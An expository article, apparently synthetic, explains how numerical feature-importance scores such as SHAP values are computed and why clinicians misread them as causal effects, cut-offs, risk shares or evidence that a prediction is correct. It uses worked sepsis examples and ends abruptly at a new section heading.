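# How clinicians interpret numerical feature-importance scores, and why the scores are often misread

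## What feature-importance scores are and how clinicians see them

Feature-importance scores are numbers that represent how much each input contributed to a prediction model's output. Developers of medical AI use them because many risk models combine dozens of measurements in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting the model. Clinicians usually see the scores as a chart beside the predicted risk.

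Suppose a model predicts that a patient in an emergency department has a 40% risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Below the prediction, a bar chart shows +20 for low blood pressure and +15 for a raised level of lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A note under the chart gives a starting figure of 5%. The chart shows how the model calculated its way from 5% to 40% for this patient. Clinicians will usually want to know other things, such as what is wrong with the patient and what to treat first, and the chart looks as if it could answer those questions too.

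Researchers call each input, such as age or blood pressure, a feature, and often call its score an attribution. A local score concerns the prediction for one patient, while a global score concerns the model's behaviour across many patients. Analysts usually calculate a global score by averaging the absolute values of the local scores. The starting figure, called the baseline, is the model's prediction for a reference patient or population, against which the software compares the current patient.

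### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method behind many medical charts of this kind. Its central rule comes from game theory and is Lloyd Shapley's way of dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the features are the players and the payoff is the difference between the baseline and the prediction.

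SHAP starts with a prediction made without any information about the patient, then adds the patient's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The size of the change can depend on the order. For example, a raised lactate may change the prediction only a little if it is added first, but a great deal if low blood pressure has already been added. SHAP therefore averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

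For the hypothetical patient, the model predicts 5% with neither finding, 15% with A alone, 10% with B alone, and 40% with both.

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| B first, then A | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

The two scores sum to 35, the percentage-point rise from 5% to 40%. A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 5. The remaining 20, more than half of the total on the chart, appear only when the patient has both findings, and the averaging adds 10 of them to each score.

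In general form, the score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in *S*. The bracket is the movement that *i* causes in the model's output when it joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which precisely that group comes before *i*. With two features each fraction is one half, so A scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20. With 22 features there are more than two million such groups for each feature, so software often estimates the sum from a random sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

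Lundberg and Lee justify this rule mainly with a uniqueness proof. They require that the scores add up to the prediction, that a missing feature get a score of zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. Some older measures fail the last one. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small decision trees that predict disease from fever and cough. Cough has more influence in the second tree, yet several popular measures rank it lower there.

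Thirty-four online participants saw the first tree, in which a patient with both symptoms has a risk of 80 against an average of 20. They divided the 60-point difference between fever and cough as they thought best. The most common choice was an equal split, which is also the SHAP answer. This is decent support for the SHAP rule as a way of sharing credit when people can see the whole model, but a clinician looking at a bar chart sees only the resulting scores.

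The proof also doesn't specify how to compute a prediction when a feature is left out. Most models cannot run without a value for every feature, such as blood pressure, so the software fills in reference values, and the scores depend on which ones it uses. In the example, the reference was a patient with neither finding. Suppose the software instead uses a population in which a quarter of patients have neither finding, a quarter have only A, a quarter have only B and a quarter have both. The average prediction is then 17.5%, and the same procedure gives A 12.5 points and B 10, although the patient, the model and the 40% prediction haven't changed. Under this baseline, a patient with only B, whose predicted risk is 10%, gets +5 points for B and −12.5 for not having A, so a normal result can also have a long bar.

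*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which studied risk models and fraud analysts rather than clinicians, compared eight versions of the Shapley calculation that differ in how they represent an absent feature. Some use a single reference value, while others draw values at random from real records, with or without taking the known features into account. This choice matters when features are correlated, because software that ignores the correlation will pair a patient's low systolic pressure with someone else's diastolic pressure and score the model's response to a combination that may hardly ever occur.

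LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an older alternative that clinicians sometimes see. The software creates altered versions of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the patient's actual data. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that with one particular choice of weights, this procedure computes Shapley values, but LIME's usual weights are chosen heuristically, and its scores need not add up to the prediction.

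### Units and charts

A bar of length 20 means little unless the reader knows its unit. The example uses probability points, which are the easiest unit to understand. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* reports a real case in which an intensive-care patient had a predicted mortality of 0.84, and the ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin contributed +0.31, or 31 points.

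Many models work internally in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a risk *p*, and SHAP software often reports scores on that scale. The invented patient's chart would then show about 1.50 for A and 1.04 for B. The same log-odds score changes risk by different amounts depending on the risk it is added to. A score of +1 raises a 5% risk to about 12.5% and a 40% risk to about 64%.

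Some displays convert the scores into percentage shares of the distance from the baseline. A's 20 points are 57% of the 35-point rise and B's 15 are 43%; computed in log-odds, they are 59% and 41%. Global scores can be converted in the same way. In *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models*, pneumonia had an average score of 0.26 out of a total of 0.72 for the seven listed features. A developer could therefore print "pneumonia, 36%" without having estimated how many cases of sepsis pneumonia causes.

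The sign of a score can also be misread. According to a figure caption in *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators*, how to read the axis depends on the reference value and on which outcome the model's output represents. If the software explains the probability of *no* sepsis rather than of sepsis, every score has the opposite sign.

A plain bar chart of local scores ranks features by the size of their scores, with one colour for scores that push the prediction up and another for those that push it down. A waterfall chart places the same scores end to end, starting at the baseline and finishing at the prediction. A force plot shows them along a single line. The invented patient's waterfall would climb from 5% to 25% with A and from 25% to 40% with B. The 25% is only where A's bar ends, and the model predicts 15% for a patient with A alone.

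A summary plot, or beeswarm, covers a whole group of patients. Each feature has a row, and each patient is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the score, and its colour shows the measured value, from low to high. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for a model of death over 20 years in 9,932 participants in an American health survey. Age had the greatest overall effect on the model's output. Systolic blood pressure had little effect for most people but a large effect for a minority with high readings, a pattern that a single global score would not show. Even with this kind of plot, it is easy to describe effects on the model as if they were effects on the body. Lundberg and colleagues wrote that extreme values "can significantly raise your risk of death", although the axis shows the model's output.

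A dependence plot spreads out one row of the beeswarm, with the measured value along the bottom and the score up the side. In Lundberg and colleagues' plot for systolic pressure, the scores rise with the pressure, but people with the same pressure have different scores because the model combines pressure with age. Colouring the dots by age shows that the model gives high pressure a higher score in younger people. A clinician used to normal ranges may well take the point where the dots cross zero for a cut-off.

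A heatmap on a medical image applies the same idea to pixels or patches, using colour to mark the areas that most affected the output. It can direct a reader to a region of an X-ray, but it does not show which property of that region affected the prediction, as a bar labelled "lactate" would.

### Where clinicians meet the scores

The best-documented commercial example is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis. A clinician orders it through the electronic health record, much like a blood test. In its authorization letter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) limited the product to emergency and hospital patients with suspected sepsis and an order for a blood culture, and ruled it out as the sole basis for a diagnosis. The model uses up to 22 features, averages the output of 1,000 decision trees, and produces a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories.

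The FDA's decision summary (available in a copy hosted by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy) includes a sample result. The patient scores 92, in the "very high" category. The section headed "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" lists a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute, a systolic pressure of 77, procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection) at 5.47, sodium, temperature, C-reactive protein and chloride. The section headed "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis" lists platelets, creatinine, an age of 56 and a white cell count of 11.5. Red bars mark the features that raised the score, green bars mark those that lowered it, and each bar's length shows the size of the SHAP value. The figures beside the names are the patient's measurements. The last line lists albumin as unavailable; the model estimates missing values from the others.

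According to the FDA, these bars show how the algorithm reached its score for this patient. They are "not intended to indicate the clinical or biological significance of the parameter", nor how much weight a clinician should give it. The headings on the screen are much less precise. "Increasing risk of sepsis" is how a doctor would describe a cause, so "increasing the score" would have been more accurate.

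The baseline is the average score of the patients on whom the developers trained the model. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that all 2,366 of these patients had a suspected infection and 32% had sepsis. Since the developers calibrated the score on the same patients, its average should be near 32. The "high" category begins at 30.6, so a patient whose red and green bars cancel out exactly would score near the bottom of that category, even though the chart looks balanced.

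The comparison group also helps explain the green bars. An age of 56 may count as lowering the score because the training patients' mean age was 64, according to the summary excerpt on Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page. A white cell count of 11.5 is slightly high by many laboratories' standards, but it also counts as lowering the score, perhaps because it is unremarkable among people with suspected infection. The FDA adds that a clinically abnormal value may contribute little when other features contribute more.

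The units are not percentage points of risk either. The FDA states that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. Other descriptions are less careful. Bhargava and colleagues describe the predictions as calibrated to the probability of sepsis, and *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* calls the output a risk probability. The validation results support the FDA's caution. At hospitals that had supplied no training data, 23 of the 33 patients (70%) who scored 87.2 or more had sepsis.

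Procalcitonin and respiratory rate were at the top of the developers' global rankings for both the training and validation patients. The order was less consistent lower down, with lactate ranking 12th of 22 in the training patients and 16th in the validation patients, even though the model was the same. *Development of an automated machine learning-based prognostic prediction model*, a paper on septic shock, says that such rankings may vary with the number of features, the sample size and the correlations among features.

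Bhargava and colleagues call their scores "interventional" SHAP values, a technical term that clinicians could easily misread. "Interventional" here refers to changing the numbers that the software feeds into the model, not to doing anything to a patient.

Before authorization, the developers tested the scores' stability by adding random measurement error to each patient's inputs 200 times and recomputing the SHAP values. Agreement met their target for every feature except temperature. A stable score can still mislead a reader who misunderstands what it measures. The FDA listed incorrect interpretation by users among the device's risks and required evidence that users can interpret the results. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) counted 235 correct readings out of 240 in a test of 30 clinicians.

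Other tools are publicly available online. *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a web calculator for patients with bleeding in the brain. The clinician enters the patient's data and receives a probability of sepsis with a force plot. Dark Daily, a trade publication for laboratories, reports on SBC-SHAP, a free site that shows how each value in a routine blood count contributed to a predicted sepsis risk. Clinicians may not use these tools at the bedside, and many probably first see these charts in journals. One figure in *Association of the systemic immune-inflammation index with consciousness disturbance*, a study of 213 patients with clots in the veins of the brain, contains a beeswarm plot, a bar chart of averages, a waterfall plot, a dependence plot and three force plots.

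### The main misreadings

All these charts describe a model's arithmetic relative to a baseline. Readers can mistake a score for:

- a causal effect, as when someone takes the +20 for low blood pressure to mean that correcting the pressure would cut the patient's risk by 20 points;
- a clinical threshold, as when someone treats the value at which a feature's score turns positive as the value at which to diagnose or treat;
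- a share of the patient's risk, as when "57%" becomes the portion of the danger that is due to finding A;
- evidence that the prediction is right, as when a list of familiar signs of sepsis under a score of 92 seems to confirm the 92.

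## What the mathematics allows a reader to conclude

In the two-finding example, the predicted risk is 40%, with low blood pressure (A) scoring 20 points and raised lactate (B) scoring 15. If a doctor changes the blood pressure in the record to a normal value, leaves the lactate alone and runs the model again, the prediction drops by 30 points, from 40% to 10%. A's 20-point score is smaller than this drop because SHAP averages the 30 points with the 10 that A adds in a patient without B.

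The model's predictions can't show how a treatment would change the patient's risk. They compare patients who arrived with different findings, and nobody has compared the same kind of patient with and without the treatment. If the doctor raises the blood pressure with a drug that narrows the blood vessels, the risk may not change at all, because the infection that lowered the pressure is still there. The risk may also fall by more than 30 points if better circulation clears the lactate as well.

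Percentage shares have a similar problem. The score for low blood pressure is 57% of the rise from 5% to 40%. But entering a normal blood pressure removes 30 of the 35 points, or 86%, and entering a normal lactate removes 25, or 71%. These percentages add up to 157% because each change removes the 20 points that depend on both findings being abnormal. When two causes work together, the shares of risk that doctors could prevent by removing each one don't have to add up to 100%, so the 57% can't be read as the share due to low blood pressure.

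A different baseline can also hide a finding that matters. Suppose the reference patient has a raised lactate and a normal blood pressure, which makes the baseline 10%. A now scores 30, and B scores 0 because the reference patient has it too. A doctor could easily conclude that lactate doesn't affect the model's output, although entering a normal lactate would still cut the prediction by 25 points. A's score now equals the effect of changing A in the record, but only because the patient and the reference differ in nothing else. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of changing one input is just one of the many differences that a Shapley value averages.

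### What a score tells the reader about the model

A positive score does not necessarily even mean that the prediction goes up when the feature goes up. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², in a population where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, and a person with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so the score is +2. But 2 is the model's highest possible output, so either raising or lowering *x* would reduce it.

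The size of a score can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent inputs, each with a mean of 0. The expected output is 0 until every input is known, so all the inputs get equal scores. For example, if the inputs are 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each input scores 0.5. Yet adding 1 to the smaller input raises the output to 11, while adding 1 to the larger one raises it only to 1.1.

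A feature can have a nonzero score even when changing it would not change this patient's prediction. Suppose a model predicts 100% if a patient has either of two findings, A and B, and 0% otherwise. Suppose also that a quarter of the population has neither finding, a quarter only A, a quarter only B, and a quarter both, so the baseline is 75%. A patient with only A gets 100%, and adding B would not change that. SHAP still assigns +37.5 points to A and −12.5 points to the absence of B.

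*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this mismatch takes many forms. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. By that definition, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score, a relevant one can score exactly 0, and both can happen in the same chart. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to yes-or-no models with any number of inputs, and shows that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. A reader therefore can't use the ranking to find the features on which this patient's prediction depends. That limit remains even if, as a defender of SHAP could fairly argue, the method was only meant to explain how a prediction differs from an average.

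*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond individual counterexamples and proves a theorem about every method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties.

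In their set-up, a user sees only the scores and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the patient. For instance, the prediction may rise with lactate or fall with it. Specificity is the chance that the user accepts the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

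$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

A feature's score depends on the model's predictions for other patients, so it doesn't determine how the prediction would change if this patient's value changed slightly. For example, two models that use only lactate could both predict 30% for a patient with a lactate of 4 and average 10% over the baseline patients. Completeness then requires a score of +20 in both, even if the first model's prediction rises by 5 points for each extra unit of lactate near 4 and the second's falls by 5. A third model could match the first exactly near 4 but average 50% over the baseline patients, whose lactate is far from 4, and its score would be −20.

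The theorem concerns the worst case within a set of models, such as neural networks, whose predictions can vary freely at inputs away from the patient's. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the scores do give the right direction. As stated, it also doesn't cover averages of decision trees, such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose predictions change in steps, although the lactate example would work just as well with steps. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The sign of the score gave the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of those curves.

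They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. One task was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would give the higher average prediction, and another was to determine whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test, so the failure isn't confined to models built to cause it. However, none of the data sets was clinical, and simpler methods, including LIME, did much better than chance on some of the tabular data sets.

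*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which covers very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. A chart of separate feature scores can therefore mislead even when the model is simple. The paper also finds that scores for groups of features can succeed where separate scores fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model enough times to answer it. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate, checking whether any of ten features has a noticeable influence could take about 20,000 runs. Doctors usually ask narrower questions, such as what the model would predict if the blood pressure were normal. Answering that takes one extra run, which in the example gave a prediction of 10%.

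### How good treatment can make a disease look protective

Running the model again gives a correct answer about the model, but the model may have learned a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. A well-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed one of the project's data sets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It contained 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died.

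A rule-learning program in the original project had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die, and Caruana and colleagues' newer model found the same pattern. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

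Suppose that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die without intensive care and 5% die with it, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. Suppose also that every asthma patient in the records received intensive care, so the records contain only the 5% rate. If few patients have asthma, an accurate model will predict a risk of about 5% for them against a baseline of about 11%, and asthma will score about −6 percentage points. A doctor who takes this to mean that asthma protects the patient might send home someone with a 20% risk of dying.

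This is confounding by treatment. Intensive care lowered the asthma patients' risk of dying, but it wasn't one of the model's inputs, so the model attributed the lower risk to asthma. More data from the same hospitals would only make the estimate of this pattern more precise. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same explanation for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk, but they hadn't confirmed it. They state that this kind of model is not causal and that experts must work out the causes.

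Experts could spot the misleading score for asthma because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. They would be much less likely to spot one for an unfamiliar blood marker. On one data set, the original team's neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients, because it worried that the networks, which nobody could inspect, might have learned other patterns like the asthma one.

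Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to give that care also needs to know what would happen without it. The model's training data include hardly any patients who went without it.

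Sensible-looking scores don't confirm that a prediction is right. SHAP scores are calculated from the model's outputs, not from whether the patient has sepsis or dies. If a model wrongly gives a patient a score of 92, the bars will still add up to the difference between the baseline and 92, and they may well include low blood pressure and fast breathing, which patients with other serious illnesses also have. An odd bar doesn't prove a mistake either, since asthma had a negative score in a model that predicted deaths accurately.

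### Why a score of zero is not a cut-off

For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, the score can be worked out by hand. Before the software knows the patient's lactate, it uses the average lactate of the reference population. Once it knows the patient's value *x*, it uses that instead. If the coefficient is *b*, the prediction moves by

$$\phi = b\,x - b\,\bar{x} = b\,(x - \bar{x}),$$

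where *x̄* is the average. The other features cancel out, so the order in which the software adds them makes no difference. Kumar and colleagues derive this for independent features, and it also holds for correlated ones if the software fills in missing values from the whole population.

The score is zero when the patient's value equals the population's average. Suppose the model adds 4 points of risk for each mmol/L of lactate, and the mean lactate is 2.0 on a general ward and 3.5 in intensive care. For a patient with a lactate of 3.5, the lactate score is 6 points if the ward is the reference population and zero if intensive care is.

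| Patient's lactate (mmol/L) | Score with the ward as baseline | Score with intensive care as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −4 | −10 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −6 |
| 3.0 | +4 | −2 |
| 3.5 | +6 | 0 |
| 5.0 | +12 | +6 |

The model has no cut-off for lactate, because each extra unit adds 4 points whatever the starting level. A doctor who reads the crossing point as a cut-off would get 2.0 from the ward chart and 3.5 from the intensive care chart, although both explain the same model. A patient with a lactate of 3.0 gets a red bar on the ward and a green one in intensive care.

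Curved relationships have the same problem. Caruana and colleagues centred each of their model's terms on the average of the training patients, as SHAP does when a model only adds terms together. In their graph for age, the predicted risk of death is flat up to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs steeply until 90, but the age term doesn't turn positive until about 70. Someone who went by where the term crosses zero would conclude that age starts to matter at 70, some 20 years after the predicted risk begins to rise. The crossing point is so late because most of the patients were between 60 and 90.

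A sudden step in the curve may reflect social or medical practice, even when it looks like a biological threshold. The graph for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance, might explain the first, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the jump at 86 may be an artefact, because the estimates are less certain there. In his 2022 talk, Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. If doctors already start treatment at a certain value, a model trained on their patients may well show a step there. A clinician who read that step as a biological threshold would be using current practice as evidence that the practice is correct.

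A curve may cover ranges in which no patient had a recorded value. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, so the model's flat line across this range wasn't based on any measurements. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

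A treatment threshold is the value above which treating does more good than harm. Even a perfect curve of risk wouldn't be enough to find it, because the threshold depends on how well the treatment works at each value and what its side effects are, and SHAP doesn't use information about either.

### Correlated features and the two kinds of SHAP

The linear calculation avoided the problem of correlated features. When features are correlated, the scores depend on how the software fills in a missing value. Conditional SHAP takes the value from patients who resemble the current patient in the features already known. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, takes it from the whole reference population.

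Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show with a tiny model how much this matters. In a clinical version, the model predicts 40% if the systolic pressure is low and 10% if it is normal, and it ignores the diastolic pressure. Half of the patients have low values for both and half have normal values for both, so the baseline is 25%. For a patient with low values, the scores are:

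| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure (used by the model) | +15 | +7.5 |
| Diastolic pressure (ignored by the model) | 0 | +7.5 |

Conditional SHAP correctly gives diastolic pressure 7.5 points because it credits a feature for the information it carries about the prediction. If a doctor knew only that the diastolic pressure was low, the systolic pressure would have to be low too, and the doctor could correctly expect a prediction of 40%. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the bar that the model uses diastolic pressure, because changing that value in the record would not change the prediction.

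Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a catch-22. Conditional SHAP requires a model of how every group of features relates to the rest, and 22 features form more than four million groups. Its scores also depend on how many versions of a measurement are on the list. In the two-finding example with the mixed population as baseline, blood pressure (A) scores 12.5 points and lactate (B) scores 10. If a third column (C) repeats the lactate result, perhaps from a second analyser, the model's predictions for real patients stay the same, but the conditional scores become 13.3 for A and 4.6 each for B and C. Blood pressure then looks almost three times as important as lactate, rather than slightly more important.

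Interventional SHAP avoids this kind of borrowed credit, but the records it creates by mixing patients' data can be impossible. If the inputs include C-reactive protein, albumin and the ratio between them, the software will combine one patient's protein levels with another patient's ratio. The model wasn't trained on such combinations, so its output for them is largely arbitrary, yet it still affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic records but behaved fairly on the unrealistic ones SHAP created, which made the explanations look fair.

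Janzing and colleagues make the best case for reading SHAP causally in their defence of the interventional version. They distinguish a patient's real lactate from the number entered into the model. Many things may influence the real lactate, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered, so in that limited sense the inputs cause the output. An input's contribution is then what happens to the output when someone sets that input and lets the others vary as they usually do, and interventional SHAP calculates averages of this kind. In their view, the conditional version was the wrong target for the original theory of SHAP, and the software was right to use the interventional version, which its developers regarded as an approximation.

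They also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone motion-sensor readings, and interventional SHAP came closer to the correct scores. This is weak evidence, because the score they took as correct, *b*(*x* − *x̄*), is the interventional one. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, start from a different point and reach the opposite conclusion, that only the conditional version fits the ordinary rules of probability and that it measures how much information each feature carries. The two sides are mostly answering different questions. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the versions agree only when the features are independent, so a chart of medical data should be labelled with the version used.

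Neither side claims that the scores show what would happen to a patient. Janzing and colleagues explicitly exclude causes outside the computer, where the outcome may cause the features. For example, sepsis lowers blood pressure, but the model predicts sepsis from blood pressure.

### Features that help by correcting other features

A model can also make good use of a feature that has no relationship with the disease at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a test for diabetes in which the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

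$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, *Y* is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and *U* is random variation. The size of the breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes, but it helps to interpret the glucose. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate and less than 0.1% after one with 100. The large breakfast accounts for the high reading, so diabetes is no longer needed to explain it.

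Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable, because it removes noise from another feature. A good model will lower its prediction after a large breakfast, so the Shapley value for a high carbohydrate intake is negative. A reader who took the bar as a causal effect would conclude that a big breakfast prevents diabetes. Choosing the interventional version doesn't prevent this misreading, even though its score describes the model correctly. In log-odds, the ideal model for this example is linear with a coefficient of −0.16 for carbohydrate, so an intake of 100 units scores −6.4 when the average is 60.

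The underlying problem is collider bias. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here breakfast and diabetes. The causes are unrelated in the population but related among patients with the same glucose, since a patient with less of one cause must have more of the other. Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a real risk factor's score. Martin and Haufe simulated patients in whom a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. High BMI had a positive effect on the prediction when they considered it alone. Its Shapley value, which averages its effect over all the groups of features, was negative because high BMI is an explanation for high blood sugar other than diabetes.

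Their remedy, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), changes what happens to the other features, which they call the context. Conventional Shapley values compare patients who happen to have the same glucose. The new method works out what would follow if someone set the glucose to a given value, regardless of what the patient ate or whether the patient has diabetes. For a feature *X* and a group *S* of other features, it calculates

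$$E[Y \mid X, \text{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \text{do}(S)],$$

where *E* is an average and "do" marks values that someone has set rather than observed. It then averages these differences with the usual Shapley weights. A glucose level set from outside carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the two stay unrelated and carbohydrate scores 0. Glucose keeps its positive score, and in the simulated patients high BMI becomes a risk factor again.

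Other researchers had already built causal knowledge into Shapley values. Martin and Haufe compare their method with the do-Shapley values of Jung and colleagues (2022), the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues (2020) and the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues (2020), which they adapt slightly. In the breakfast example, the methods give these results:

| Method | What it calculates | High glucose | Large breakfast |
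|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Shapley | Change in the expected outcome among patients with the same observed values | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Causal Shapley | Change in the model's output when someone sets the features | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| do-Shapley | Change in the disease when someone sets the features | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | Conventional differences, but adding causes before their effects | Raises the score | 0 |
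| cc-Shapley | Change in the expected outcome when someone sets only the other features | Raises the score | 0 |

Martin and Haufe count do-Shapley's two zeros as a failure because glucose is obviously useful for diagnosing diabetes. But the zeros are correct for a doctor considering treatment, since in this example diabetes raises glucose, and lowering glucose wouldn't remove the diabetes. For the same reason, glucose's positive cc-Shapley score is not a treatment effect. cc-Shapley sets the other features but only observes the one it is scoring, so an ordinary association between that feature and the disease still counts toward the score. The method prevents one particular illusion, but it doesn't establish whether changing a feature would change the disease.

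cc-Shapley also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to supply a diagram of what causes what, and the method assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. The developer must fit two models for every combination of a feature and a context, and the scores no longer have to add up to the prediction. The only real data in the paper concern eight proteins in cells, for which biologists had a causal diagram. High levels of one protein had mixed or negative conventional scores but slightly positive cc-Shapley scores, which are consistent with the protein's association with the target when considered alone.

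### When a causal reading is valid

Causal claims about how a model's inputs affect its output require the fewest assumptions. With interventional SHAP, a feature that the model ignores always scores 0. If the model is linear, replacing one patient's lactate value with another's changes the output by exactly the difference between their lactate scores. If the model combines features so that the effect of one depends on the others, the score is an average of different effects, and the doctor has to run the model again with the new value to find the effect for a particular patient.

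A causal statement about the patient must meet several further conditions. The feature must affect the outcome rather than result from it, which rules out many of the signs used to diagnose sepsis. The model must include whatever influences both the feature and the outcome, such as the severity of the infection. The data must include enough comparable patients with and without the feature, but the pneumonia records had too few asthma patients treated outside intensive care. The doctor must also have a treatment that changes the feature without affecting the outcome in some other way.

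The effect a model assigns to one input also depends on its other inputs. If low blood pressure causes the raised lactate, a model that includes lactate will leave the harm that occurs through lactate out of the effect of blood pressure. In the two-finding example, changing the recorded pressure to normal lowers the prediction from 40% to 10%, but a treatment that normalised both findings would lower it to 5%. Martin and Haufe prove that observing the context features gives the same result as setting them if the disease causes none of the features involved and no other variable influences both those features and the disease. A Shapley value averages over every possible group of features, so a condition of this kind has to hold for every group. Sarpong and Commey write that studies rarely state the assumptions needed for a causal reading, and that the data satisfy them even more rarely.

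Importance and causal strength may still be correlated in practice. In *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction*, Hou, Rabbani and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to compare a tree-based model's importance scores (not SHAP values) with the causal strengths that an automatic search for causes assigned to the same features. The two rankings were strongly correlated, but the importance scores did not distinguish causes of heart failure from its effects. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the search may have recovered the structure of a neural network as much as the causes of the disease. For the search, Hou and colleagues replaced the diagnosis with the network's estimate of its likelihood, calculated from the same records, and left out the patients whom the network had misclassified.

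A randomized trial comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Suppose that chance decides which half of the patients receive a drug, that the drug lowers everyone's risk by 10 points, and that a linear model includes the drug as a feature along with measurements taken before treatment. Nothing confounds the comparison, and the coefficient of −10 is the true effect. But the feature is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, so its baseline average is 0.5. For a treated patient, the formula *b*(*x* − *x̄*) gives −10 × (1 − 0.5), and the chart shows a score of −5, which is half the drug's benefit.

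## How medical papers describe these scores

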